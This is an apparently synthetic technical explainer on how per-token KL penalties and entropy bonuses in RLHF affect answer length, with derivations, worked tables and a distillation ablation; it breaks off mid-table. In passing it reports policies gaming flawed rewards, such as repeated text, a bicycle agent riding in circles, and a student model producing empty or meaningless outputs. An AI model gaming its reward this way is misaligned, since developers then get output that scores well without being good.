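# KL penalties and entropy bonuses as per-token rewards, and their effect on answer length

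## What are the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, and why do they act at every token?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate existing text. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they prefer. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token.

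Reward models make mistakes, and long training against one tends to expose them. Typical results, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which subtracts more from the reward as the policy drifts further from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the supervised model from which reinforcement learning started. Some developers also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choice of the next token random.

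Both terms apply at every token and add up over the answer, so a 300-token answer has 300 of these small amounts and a 30-token answer has 30. As a result, terms that developers introduced to control what the policy writes can also affect the length of its answers.

### An answer as a chain of choices

Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) describes this as reinforcement learning, where the tokens so far are the state and the next token is the action. The answer stops when the software draws a special end token. Choosing that token is also an action, so the policy gives it some probability at every position, and training can raise or lower that probability.

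*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) treats the end token as one more symbol, which helps with the mathematics. The probability of a finished answer is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token. Without the end token's probability, the product would be the probability that an answer begins with those tokens.

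*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the setup that became standard. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the whole response once, not token by token, and the episode ends. The InstructGPT team applied the KL penalty at each token, however, which makes it a dense reward.

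### Log-ratios, KL divergence and entropy

Let π stand for the policy, ρ for the reference model, and s for the state (the prompt plus the tokens so far). If the policy draws token a in state s, the log-ratio of that token is

log π(a | s) − log ρ(a | s).

The log-ratio is positive when the policy gives the token more probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives less. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. A log-ratio of 1 nat means the token is about 2.72 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and 0.69 nats means it is about twice as probable.

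The KL penalty on an answer is β times the sum of its log-ratios. The coefficient β sets how many points of reward-model score are subtracted for each nat of drift. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a β of 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts.

The KL divergence in state s is the average log-ratio over the policy's own choices:

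KL(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [log π(a | s) − log ρ(a | s)].

A single log-ratio can be negative, but this average cannot. Take a state with only two possible tokens, to which the policy gives probabilities 0.90 and 0.10 and the reference model 0.95 and 0.05. Nine times in ten the policy draws the first token, with a log-ratio of −0.054, which is a small payment to the policy. One time in ten it draws the second, with a log-ratio of +0.693. The average is +0.021 nats. (The sampled log-ratio is the simplest of three common estimates of KL, k1, k2 and k3, and the choice among them starts to matter once the KL term moves from the reward into the loss.)

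Entropy measures how random the policy's choice is, without reference to any other model:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) · log π(a | s).

The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, and then it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its maximum entropy is about 10.8 nats.

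Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL gives an identity:

KL(s) = [−Σₐ π(a | s) · log ρ(a | s)] − H(s).

The part in brackets is the cross-entropy, which is large when the policy favours tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. In the two-token example, the cross-entropy is 0.346 nats and the entropy is 0.325, so the KL divergence is again 0.021. Subtracting β·KL(s) from the reward therefore rewards tokens to which the reference model assigns high probability and adds an entropy bonus of weight β. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the term "plays the role of an entropy bonus". A separate entropy bonus with weight α raises the total weight on entropy to α + β.

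Jaques and colleagues found that when they added only log ρ to the task reward, the best policy was deterministic and always took the highest-valued token. When they also subtracted log π, the entropy term, the best policy spread its probability over tokens in proportion to the exponential of their value.

### From tokens to whole answers

The KL penalty is usually written for the complete answer. The InstructGPT objective, for instance, subtracts β·log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)], where x is the prompt and y the answer. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of y under each of the two models, π and ρ, is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm turns these products into sums, so the log-ratio of the answer is exactly the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, including the end token.

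Now average over answers that the policy itself writes. Suppose an answer has reached state sₜ. Averaged over the next draw, the log-ratio at that position is KL(sₜ), by definition. Adding up the positions gives

KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[KL(s₁) + KL(s₂) + … + KL(s_T)],

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and varies from one answer to the next. To handle the varying T, Amini and colleagues let the process run on forever after the end token, producing nothing but further end tokens. Both models give those a probability of 1, so each contributes log 1 = 0. They also use the formula to build a better estimator: replacing each sampled log-ratio by the exact KL(sₜ) leaves the expected value unchanged and never increases the variance. The entropy of a whole answer obeys the same rule and equals the expected sum of the token entropies.

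Deducting the KL penalty token by token gives a cleaner training signal than deducting it all at the end, together with the reward model's score. The total is the same either way if rewards are undiscounted, but with per-token deductions, the return for a late token excludes the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which the late token could not affect.

This example uses an invented four-token answer to a prompt asking for the capital of France, with β = 0.1 and a reward-model score of 1.0. Each token's return-to-go, in the last column, is the sum of all rewards from that token to the end of the answer.

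| Token | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.182 | −0.018 | 0.808 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.054 | +0.005 | 0.826 |
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.693 | −0.069 | 0.821 |
| end token | 0.60 | 0.20 | +1.099 | 1 − 0.110 = +0.890 | 0.890 |

The log-ratios sum to 1.92 nats. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the same result. The policy assigns the whole answer a probability of 0.259 and the reference model assigns it 0.038, a ratio of 6.8, whose logarithm is 1.92. The KL penalty is 0.192 and the total return is 0.808.

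Two entries matter for length. The word "It" has a log-ratio of only 0.182, but its return-to-go includes the deductions on everything after it. Putting KL in the reward treats each log-ratio as a fixed number and counts it against earlier tokens too. The end token has the largest log-ratio of the four because the policy is three times as likely as the reference model to stop after "Paris", so stopping also incurs a KL penalty.

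### When it pays to keep writing

Suppose every token carries the same extra reward c, negative for a charge and positive for a payment. The policy has reached a point where it could end the answer, and the alternative is to write n more tokens and end then. Stopping yields the score of the short answer. Continuing yields the score of the long answer plus n·c. Continuing therefore pays only if

(score of the long answer) − (score of the short answer) > −n·c.

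With c = −0.002 and n = 100, the gain in score must exceed 0.2 for the extra tokens to raise the return. An average KL of 0.02 nats per token with β = 0.1 gives this value of c. If c is +0.002 instead, the same hundred tokens raise the return even if they lower the score by any amount less than 0.2. In both cases c creates a length incentive, a change in expected return that comes from length rather than quality. The score difference on the left may also depend partly on length, since learned reward models often give long answers higher scores.

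Unlike the constant c, a real KL penalty varies from token to token, and the policy can shrink it by moving back towards the reference model. We can still judge any dense term by the same rule, which is to add up what it would contribute over the extra tokens and compare that sum with the change in the final score.

If the reference model gave all V tokens the same probability, the identity above would reduce to KL(s) = log V − H(s). A KL penalty against this uniform model differs from an entropy bonus of equal weight only by a constant per token, log V times the weight. This constant has no effect on training when answers have a fixed length, but it can dominate when the policy can choose the end token, because its total then depends on how long the answer is. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a weight of 0.01, the constant is 0.108 per token, or 10.8 over a hundred tokens.

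### Why a baseline does not remove the incentive

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms reduce noise by subtracting a baseline from the return before they update the policy. The baseline is an estimate of the expected return from the current state. Subtracting it might also seem to cancel a constant per-token penalty, since a good estimate already includes the penalties still to come.

Subtracting a baseline does not cancel the effect of per-token penalties on length, because the baseline is the same number whichever action follows. Suppose a short answer scores 0.70 and a long one scores 0.80 but has a hundred more tokens, each with a penalty of −0.002. The returns are 0.70 for stopping and 0.60 for continuing, and a baseline of 0.65 turns them into +0.05 and −0.05. Training still pushes towards stopping, as it would without the baseline, even though the longer answer has the better score.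 In general, a baseline b contributes b·Σₐ π(a | s)·∇log π(a | s) to the expected update. This equals b times the gradient of Σₐ π(a | s), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

Some added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. They assign each state s a potential Φ(s) and add the reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. They proved that adding rewards of this form preserves the optimal policy, and that no other form is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the task.

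The reason is that the intermediate potentials cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that for an episode ending after N steps, shaping changes the return by γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The start term doesn't depend on any action, so it can't change the best policy. The end term can, because the final state depends on what the policy did. In his example, one final state has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, reward plus final potential is 110 for the first state and 1,000 for the second, so shaping favors the state with no true reward. His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, which for a language model means at the end of every finished answer, long or short.

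A constant reward of −0.002 per token is not potential-based shaping. To write it that way, Φ would have to fall by 0.002 with each token and then return to zero at the end token, which would add 0.2 back to the reward for a hundred-token answer. An ordinary per-token penalty has no such final addition. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a well-known example with positive rewards, from a 1998 experiment. The experimenters rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for moving towards a goal and did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

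The KL penalty is meant to shift the optimum towards answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. Ziegler and colleagues state that the best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), where ρ is the reference model, r is the score and β is the penalty's coefficient. The earliest experiments were poorly suited to showing how much of this shift is a change in length.

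### Where the penalty came from

Jaques and colleagues applied KL control, an existing idea from control theory, to networks that generate sequences such as melodies and chemical formulas. Each network first learned from data. The melody network, for example, trained on 30,000 songs, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for following rules of music theory while the KL term kept it close to what it had learned.

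In the chemistry experiment, the model learned to collect reward by producing the one-letter molecule "N" over and over, or long strings of carbon atoms, and the researchers added penalties for sequences shorter than any in the training data. The hand-written chemistry reward caused this behavior, so it isn't evidence about the KL term. The researchers' discounting would also have weakened a length incentive. With a discount factor γ, a constant per-token penalty c over any number of further tokens sums to at most c/(1 − γ), which is 2c at the γ = 0.5 of the music experiment and 20c at the γ = 0.95 of the chemistry experiment. Ziegler and colleagues used γ = 1, where the sum has no such limit.

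They also gave the penalty the form it now has in RLHF, where β times the log-ratio is subtracted from a learned reward. In some experiments they chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller raise or lower β by up to 2 per cent per update. The target was 10 nats for continuations with positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description. Over 24 tokens, these targets average 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token, more than ten times the 0.02 in the example above.

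But the policy had almost no control over length in that work. The paper defines the output as a sequence of exactly n tokens, and in the style tasks the policy always wrote 24. When human judgements supplied the reward, the team cut the text at a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 and gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without one. Summaries ran to at most 75 tokens, with the same fixed score if no line break fell between tokens 55 and 75. If the KL sum covered every generated token, shorter continuations could not reduce the penalty. If it stopped at the cut, the number of tokens it covered could vary by only about eight in the style tasks and twenty in the summaries. Neither task could have revealed a large effect of the KL penalty on length, in either direction.

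InstructGPT applied the same penalty to a general assistant, whose prompts ranged from factual questions to story requests, so answers had no common length. The KL penalty has since become the most common safeguard of its kind in RLHF, and Lambert still describes it that way in 2026. But its use is narrowing. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that many recipes for reasoning models and agents, where a program checks the result instead of a reward model, have dropped the penalty. The Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 trained without it. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0.

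## Does the KL penalty favour shorter answers?

The KL penalty favours shorter answers when the policy has drifted from the reference model in ways that do not raise its score. If all of the drift raises the score, it does not favour them. Between two answers with equal scores, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds, even if one is ten times as long as the other. Both results follow mathematically from these assumptions about the drift.

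### The cost of each further token

In the standard set-up, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes, an answer that stops early collects its final score after fewer per-token deductions.

On average these deductions are never negative. The reason is that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Applied to the ratio ρ/π in any state s, this gives

−KL(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · log[ρ(a | s) / π(a | s)] ≤ log Σₐ ρ(a | s) = log 1 = 0.

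KL(s) is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. Each additional token generated in a state where they differ therefore adds to the expected penalty.

If the policy has drifted by an average of d nats per token, each further token adds βd to the KL penalty. With β = 0.05 and d = 0.02, each token adds 0.001, so 100 further tokens add 0.1 and 400 add 0.4. A longer answer has to make up this difference with a higher score.

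With KL in the reward, the gradient for early tokens includes the KL penalties on the tokens after them, as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, so these penalties count against the choice to continue. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) describes a model that alternates between writing an attempt and deciding whether to try again or stop, and it splits the KL penalty into a part for the text and a part for the decisions. Each decision is a single token, but the return-to-go of "try again" includes the penalties on the whole next attempt, which may have hundreds of tokens. At a penalty of 0.001 per token, a second attempt of 200 tokens reduces the return by 0.2. With a pass/fail score of 1 or 0, trying again is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.

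Single log-ratios can still be negative, but their total is less likely to be negative as an answer grows. In the earlier two-token example, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10 under the policy and 0.95 and 0.05 under the reference model. Over a hundred such positions, the expected total is 2.1 nats, though about one answer in five has a negative total. Over four hundred positions, the expected total is 8.3 nats, and about one answer in forty has a negative total.

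An answer is also unlikely to gain much this way. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the ratio ρ(y)/π(y) is at most 1, so the chance that an answer's log-ratios sum to −3 nats or less is at most e⁻³, about 5 per cent, whatever its length. No such limit applies to positive totals. All of this assumes that the software draws each token from the same probabilities used in the log-ratio. If it always took the likelier token in the example, every log-ratio would be −0.054, and the KL term would add to the reward at every token.

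### The cost follows drift, and tokens only indirectly

The KL penalty can look like a penalty on the number of tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) comes close to this view when it warns that the same content gets a different KL total if the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, splits it differently. Its example is a rare word, which splits into more pieces and so gets a higher total penalty.

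Splitting a word into more pieces does not generally increase its KL penalty. Suppose the policy gives a word a probability of 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.01. The word's log-ratio is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the word has four pieces, their probabilities multiply to 0.02 under the policy and 0.01 under the reference model, so their log-ratios also sum to 0.69. The number of pieces matters only if it changes the word's probabilities. The *Guide* notes that the first piece of a word largely determines the later ones, so both models give the later pieces a probability close to 1, and their log-ratios are close to zero.

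By the same reasoning, long stretches of an answer can add almost nothing to the penalty if the policy and the reference model agree almost exactly there, as they may when the answer copies out a table. The figure of 0.4 for 400 tokens holds only if the policy keeps drifting at 0.02 nats per token for as long as it writes. The exact optimum shows whether a good policy would drift like that.

### The best policy under the penalty

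Ziegler and colleagues stated the form of the optimum, and a short derivation shows why length has no place in it. Fix a prompt and let r(y) be the score of answer y. Define

Z = Σ_y ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β) and π*(y) = ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The number Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β·[log π*(y) − log ρ(y)] + β·log Z.

Now put this expression for r(y) into the expected return of any policy π. The log ρ terms cancel, which leaves

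E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ ρ) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only if π = π*. So π* is the best policy, and its expected return is β·log Z. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on training small models to answer questions in other languages from English documents, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Because the end token counts as a token, π* is a single distribution over answers of all lengths.

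For two answers y₁ and y₂, the formula gives

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β).

If two answers have equal scores, the last factor is 1 and the odds between them are the same as under the reference model. With β = 0.05, a score advantage of 0.05 multiplies those odds by 2.72, whether both answers are one line long or one is a line and the other an essay.

The rearranged equation for r(y) also implies that, under π*, the score minus the KL penalty equals β·log Z for every answer. If one answer scores higher than another, its penalty is larger by exactly the same amount, and the penalty for a low-scoring answer can be negative. So a policy at the optimum cannot raise its return by moving probability towards shorter or longer answers.

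This also limits how far π* can drift from the reference model. The total log-ratio of an answer under π* is r(y)/β − log Z, which depends on the answer's score, not its length. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the total stays between −20 and +20 nats whether the answer has 40 tokens or 4,000, so the average drift per token must shrink as answers get longer.

The limit is much tighter when a program marks answers as right or wrong. If the reference model is right a quarter of the time, the best policy at β = 0.05 is almost always right, and it makes each right answer about four times as probable as the reference model does. Each right answer then has a log-ratio of about log 4, or 1.39 nats, which averages 0.0035 nats per token over 400 tokens. A policy that drifts by 0.02 nats per token over the same answer accumulates 8 nats, nearly six times the amount needed for that accuracy.

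The same optimum can be written token by token. Let Z(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the ways in which the reference model might complete the text from state s, and let Z(s, a) be that average after token a. Then

π*(a | s) = ρ(a | s) · Z(s, a)/Z(s).

For the end token, Z(s, a) is exp(r/β) for the answer as it stands. For any other token, it includes every possible continuation, short or long.

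Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, prove a result of the same form for a student model that minimises its average KL divergence from several teachers. They illustrate how strongly the continuations can affect an early choice with an expert teacher weighted 0.9 and a teacher that chooses at random weighted 0.1. The expert picks the right first token 99 per cent of the time. Its later choices are nearly certain after the right token and coin flips after the wrong one. For a one-token response, the student's target gives the right token a probability of 0.98. At 40 tokens their formula gives about 0.85, and from 68 tokens on the wrong token is more likely.

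The reversal happens because the random teacher's influence raises the weight of branches with many different continuations, and this effect multiplies with each position. Di and colleagues fixed the length of all responses, so the example isn't evidence about when a policy stops. But it shows that, at a KL optimum, the number of remaining tokens can change the first choice even when nothing directly penalizes or rewards length.

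### The lengths of the best policy's answers

Adding up π*(y) over all answers of length L gives the length distribution at the optimum:

p*(L) = p_ρ(L) · E_ρ[exp(r/β) | L] / Z.

Here p_ρ(L) is the probability that the reference model writes an answer of length L, and the next factor averages exp(r/β) over its answers of that length. If this average is the same at every length, the best policy has the same length distribution as the reference model. The KL penalty thus keeps answer lengths close to the reference model's, so a verbose reference model leads to verbose answers.

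How the lengths shift depends on the spread of scores at each length as well as their average. The exponential gives high scores extra weight, so a wider spread raises the average of exp(r/β) even if the mean score stays the same. If the scores at some length follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the average of exp(r/β) at that length is exp(m/β + v/(2β²)).

Suppose β = 0.05 and short and long answers have the same mean score, but the standard deviation of the scores is 0.05 for short answers and 0.10 for long ones. The variance term is then 0.5 for short answers and 2.0 for long ones, so the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of e^1.5, about 4.5. If the reference model wrote long answers half the time, the best policy writes them 82 per cent of the time. Short answers would need a mean score 0.075 higher to cancel the shift.

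The best policy can select the best long answers even if the typical one is not good, and a wider spread of scores gives it more to select from. However, real scores may not follow a bell curve, and with a small β the result depends heavily on rare, very high scores that a training run may never sample, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

When scores are pass/fail and β is small, the best policy's answers have almost the same distribution of lengths as the reference model's correct answers. Suppose the reference model writes short and long answers equally often, and gets 20 per cent of the short ones and 40 per cent of the long ones right. The best policy then writes about two long answers for every short one. The scores cause this shift towards long answers, and they would cause a shift towards short ones if short answers were correct more often.

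### When drift raises no score

The per-token penalty is compatible with the length-free optimum because the optimal policy drifts from the reference model only where this raises the score. A policy in the middle of training usually drifts in other ways too. An update that improves one kind of answer changes parameters throughout the network, and may alter word choice where wording doesn't affect the score. A small network may also be unable to match the reference model in every state. This extra drift adds to the penalty with each token without raising the score.

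A simple case shows how much this matters. The policy first chooses between a short branch and a long one. Both lead to the same score R, and the reference model takes each half the time. Every answer in the long branch carries 2 nats of useless drift that the policy cannot remove. If it takes the long branch with probability q, its expected return is

R − β·[q·log(q/0.5) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/0.5) + 2q].

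The first two terms in the brackets are the penalty for changing the reference model's even split, and the third is the penalty for the useless drift. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(q/(1 − q)) = −2, so the best q is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12 per cent.

When the two branches score equally, the split between them doesn't depend on β, because a smaller β weakens the pull towards the short branch and the resistance to leaving the even split by the same factor. β matters when the scores differ. If the long branch scores higher by g, its log-odds become g/β − 2, so its share returns to one half when g = 2β. With β = 0.05, that is a difference of 0.1, which equals the KL penalty on 100 tokens at 0.02 nats each.

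The next table extends the calculation to other lengths, with the same β and the same drift per token.

| Extra tokens in the long branch | Useless drift (nats) | Best share with equal scores | Score gain that restores one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 27% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2 | 12% | 0.10 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.20 |
| 400 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.40 |

The shares fall steeply, but the gain in return can be small. In the 100-token case, lowering the share from one half to 12 per cent reduces the expected KL from 1 nat to 0.57, which raises the return by only 0.02. Training on noisy scores may take a long time to respond to such a small difference.

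If the policy can unlearn the drift, the optimum returns to an even split between short and long answers, but training may favour short answers for a while first. If the long branch has about a hundred positions, each like the two-token example, correcting one position reduces the penalty by about 0.02 nats per long answer, while avoiding the branch removes all 2 nats. With a separate parameter for each choice and exact gradients, the share of long answers first drops from one half to between a fifth and a quarter. It then recovers slowly, because the policy has fewer chances to correct long answers when it writes fewer of them. In a real network the hundred positions share parameters and could improve together, so the dip might be much smaller.

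Which length the penalty favours also depends on which branch contains the useless drift. If the 2 nats of drift were in the short branch, perhaps because training had given brief answers an unusual style, the same calculation would leave that branch with 12 per cent of the probability and favour the long one. Long answers are more exposed simply because they have more positions where drift can accumulate.

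This distinction resolves an apparent conflict in *Distill Where the Student Goes*. The paper derives the length-free optimum but also warns that a penalty summed over tokens "can undesirably favor shorter outputs". It argues that the sum equals the number of tokens times the mean KL per token, so a fixed β acts like a penalty on the mean with strength β times the length. That is correct if the mean KL per token is the same for short and long answers. At the optimum for a summed penalty, however, the score sets the total KL, so the mean falls as the answer gets longer. The researchers trained with the mean and did not report a comparison with the sum, so the warning is not backed by a measurement.

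### Evidence from distillation

The main evidence that a summed KL term shortened answers comes from *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a study of distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. The student wrote its own answers and was trained to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher, summed over each answer. This is the KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model, β = 1 and no score.

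With no score, the optimum is an exact copy of the teacher, including its answer lengths, so a student that could copy the teacher perfectly would gain nothing by writing shorter answers. But in the experiment that tested the method's components, the student was a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and the teacher had 1.5 billion. Such a student is unlikely to match the teacher everywhere, and any remaining mismatch is useless drift.

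Gu and colleagues report the failure that the two-branch calculation predicts. They write that the summed return favours short sentences, which "causes the student model to output empty responses". A simple calculation makes this plausible. If a student always stops at once, its total KL is the negative natural log of the teacher's probability of doing the same. If that probability is one in a thousand, the total is 6.9 nats. A student that writes full answers and differs from the teacher by 0.05 nats per token reaches the same total after about 138 tokens. For answers longer than that, the empty answer has the lower loss.

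Gu and colleagues' remedy was length normalisation, which divides the future part of the return by the number of tokens it covers. They also used teacher-mixed sampling, which draws each training token from a blend of 20 per cent teacher and 80 per cent student, to keep degenerate text out of the training data. A third technique, single-step decomposition, computes the current token's part of the gradient exactly, to reduce noise. They tested the three techniques by removing one at a time and measuring Rouge-L, which scores the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. The test set was 500 held-out examples from Dolly, a collection of instructions with human-written responses.

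| Training method | Rouge-L, validation set | Rouge-L, Dolly test set |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.4 | 24.6 |
| Without length normalisation | 17.4 | 14.7 |
| Without teacher-mixed sampling | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| Without single-step decomposition | 27.0 | 23.7 |

Removing length normalisation lowered scores by far the most, by about ten points on each set. Without it, or without teacher-mixed sampling, the students soon learned to write repeated, short or meaningless strings to which the teacher gave high probability. Their KL divergence from the teacher kept falling while their answers got worse, as one would expect if a limited student can lower its total KL most easily by avoiding full answers.

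The common account is right that Gu and colleagues added length normalisation to *MiniLLM* because the summed KL term led to short outputs. The ablation is weaker evidence than its ten-point drop suggests, because the paper does not report answer lengths, and repetition and nonsense also lower Rouge-L. The one clearly truncated answer it prints, "We to know", came from a student trained without teacher-mixed sampling. Normalisation also makes the training signal smaller and less noisy on long answers, which may account for some of the improvement.

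The effect is probably weaker in RLHF than it was in this experiment. The student in *MiniLLM* had no score to gain by writing a full answer, so even a small mismatch per token could favour an empty one. A policy with a reward model usually loses a lot of score if it says nothing, and with β = 0.05 a score difference of 0.1 offsets the penalty on 2 nats of drift. The policy also usually starts as an exact copy of the reference model, with no drift, whereas a small student differs from its teacher from the first update. Even in distillation, some training runs have made answers longer.

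## Does it matter whether the KL term sits in the reward or in the loss?

The placement matters for answer length because it determines which choices the penalty discourages. With KL in the reward, each token's log-ratio counts against every earlier token, including the choice to keep writing. With KL in the loss, it counts only against the token itself, so drift in a long continuation doesn't make the policy less likely to begin one. This difference follows from the mathematics, but published experiments compare the placements on accuracy and stability, with almost no data on answer length.

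### Three estimates of KL from one token

The exact KL divergence in a state is a sum over the whole vocabulary, which in current models typically has 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, according to Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*. Storing both models' probabilities for all of them at every position takes a lot of memory, so most training software estimates the divergence from the one token it sampled. John Schulman described three such estimates in a 2020 blog post. If ℓ is the log-ratio of the sampled token, they are

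k1 = ℓ,  k2 = ℓ²/2,  k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ,

where e^(−ℓ) is the same as ρ/π, the reference model's probability divided by the policy's.

The earlier two-token state, where the policy chooses the first token 90 per cent of the time, shows how they behave.

| Estimate | First token (ℓ = −0.054) | Second token (ℓ = +0.693) | Average over the policy's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.054 | 0.693 | 0.0207 |
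| k2 | 0.0015 | 0.240 | 0.0253 |
| k3 | 0.0015 | 0.193 | 0.0207 |

Both k1 and k3 average to the true divergence, while k2 averages somewhat too high. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and its values are much less scattered, with a standard deviation about a quarter of k1's. k3 adds ρ/π − 1 to the log-ratio, which cancels much of the noise and leaves the average unchanged because ρ/π averages exactly 1 over the policy's choices.

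These properties made k3 popular. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, adds k3 to the loss at every token. But training uses the estimate's gradient, which can be wrong even when the estimate's value is accurate.

### What each estimate does in each place

The loss is the number that training tries to make small, and the gradient gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. The expected value of a KL estimate k depends on those parameters in two ways, since they determine both the value of k for a given text and how often the policy writes that text. Its gradient therefore has two parts:

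∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y | x)].

The path-wise part of the gradient changes the value of the KL estimate for a fixed sampled text. The score-function part holds the estimate fixed and moves probability towards texts where it is low.

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has a path-wise part and a score-function part, and each placement keeps only one of them. Putting KL in the loss keeps the path-wise part, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the random draw of a token. If KL is in the reward, training treats the estimate as a fixed number, which leaves only the score-function part. Whether dropping the other part does any harm depends on the estimate. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, analyze the loss placements and warn that the resulting error might affect several open-source projects.

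In the next table, the weight is the number that multiplies ∇log π for a sampled token. A larger weight lowers the token's probability more. The last column assumes on-policy training, in which the policy being updated is the one that generated the answers.

| Estimate and place | Weight on a token | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | its ℓ plus all later ℓ | correct gradient for the whole answer's KL |
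| k1 in the loss | 1 | none, only noise |
| k2 in the reward | its ℓ²/2 plus all later ones | biased |
| k2 in the loss | ℓ | correct for the current state, ignores later ones |
| k3 in the reward | its k3 plus all later ones | biased at the token itself |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − e^(−ℓ) | reduces a different divergence, ignores later states |

When k1 is in the loss, the reference model drops out of the gradient because its probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters. The gradient of each token's log-probability then gets a weight of 1, so the term's contribution averages to zero, just as a baseline's does. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, and its training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run without a KL term.

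GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which does pull the policy towards the reference model. On average it follows the gradient of KL(ρ ‖ π), often called the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's choices instead of the policy's. For small log-ratios, the weight 1 − e^(−ℓ) is close to ℓ, and the two divergences hardly differ. Liu and colleagues point out that they differ a great deal for large ones. The weight never exceeds 1, however much the policy overuses a token, but it can be very negative when the policy underuses one. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the weight is −99, compared with −4.6 for k2.

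The forward KL also has a different optimum. Treating the whole answer as one choice, Tang and Munos give the best policy as βρ(y)/(λ − r(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With pass/fail scores, β = 0.05 and a reference model that is right a quarter of the time, this policy still answers wrongly 3.7 per cent of the time, whereas the exponential optimum from the previous section does so about six times in a billion. Under both formulas, answers with equal scores keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model.

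The most troublesome case is k3 in the reward. The full gradient of k3 is the gradient of the intended KL, and its path-wise part is the gradient of the forward KL. A reward term uses only the score-function part, which is the gradient of the intended KL minus that of the forward KL. Training therefore lowers the intended KL while raising the forward KL. In a single state, this can push the policy away from the reference model.

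Suppose the policy ends its answer with probability 0.02 where the reference model would do so with probability 0.05. The log-ratio of the end token is −0.916, so a k1 penalty in the reward raises the token's probability, as it should. The k3 value is 0.584 for the end token and 0.0005 for continuing, so a k3 penalty in the reward makes the end token even less likely.

### Which choices pay for a long answer

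Take an answer of three tokens with log-ratios 0.1, 0.0 and 0.4, where the third is the end token. The placements give these weights, before multiplication by β:

| | First token | Second token | End token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
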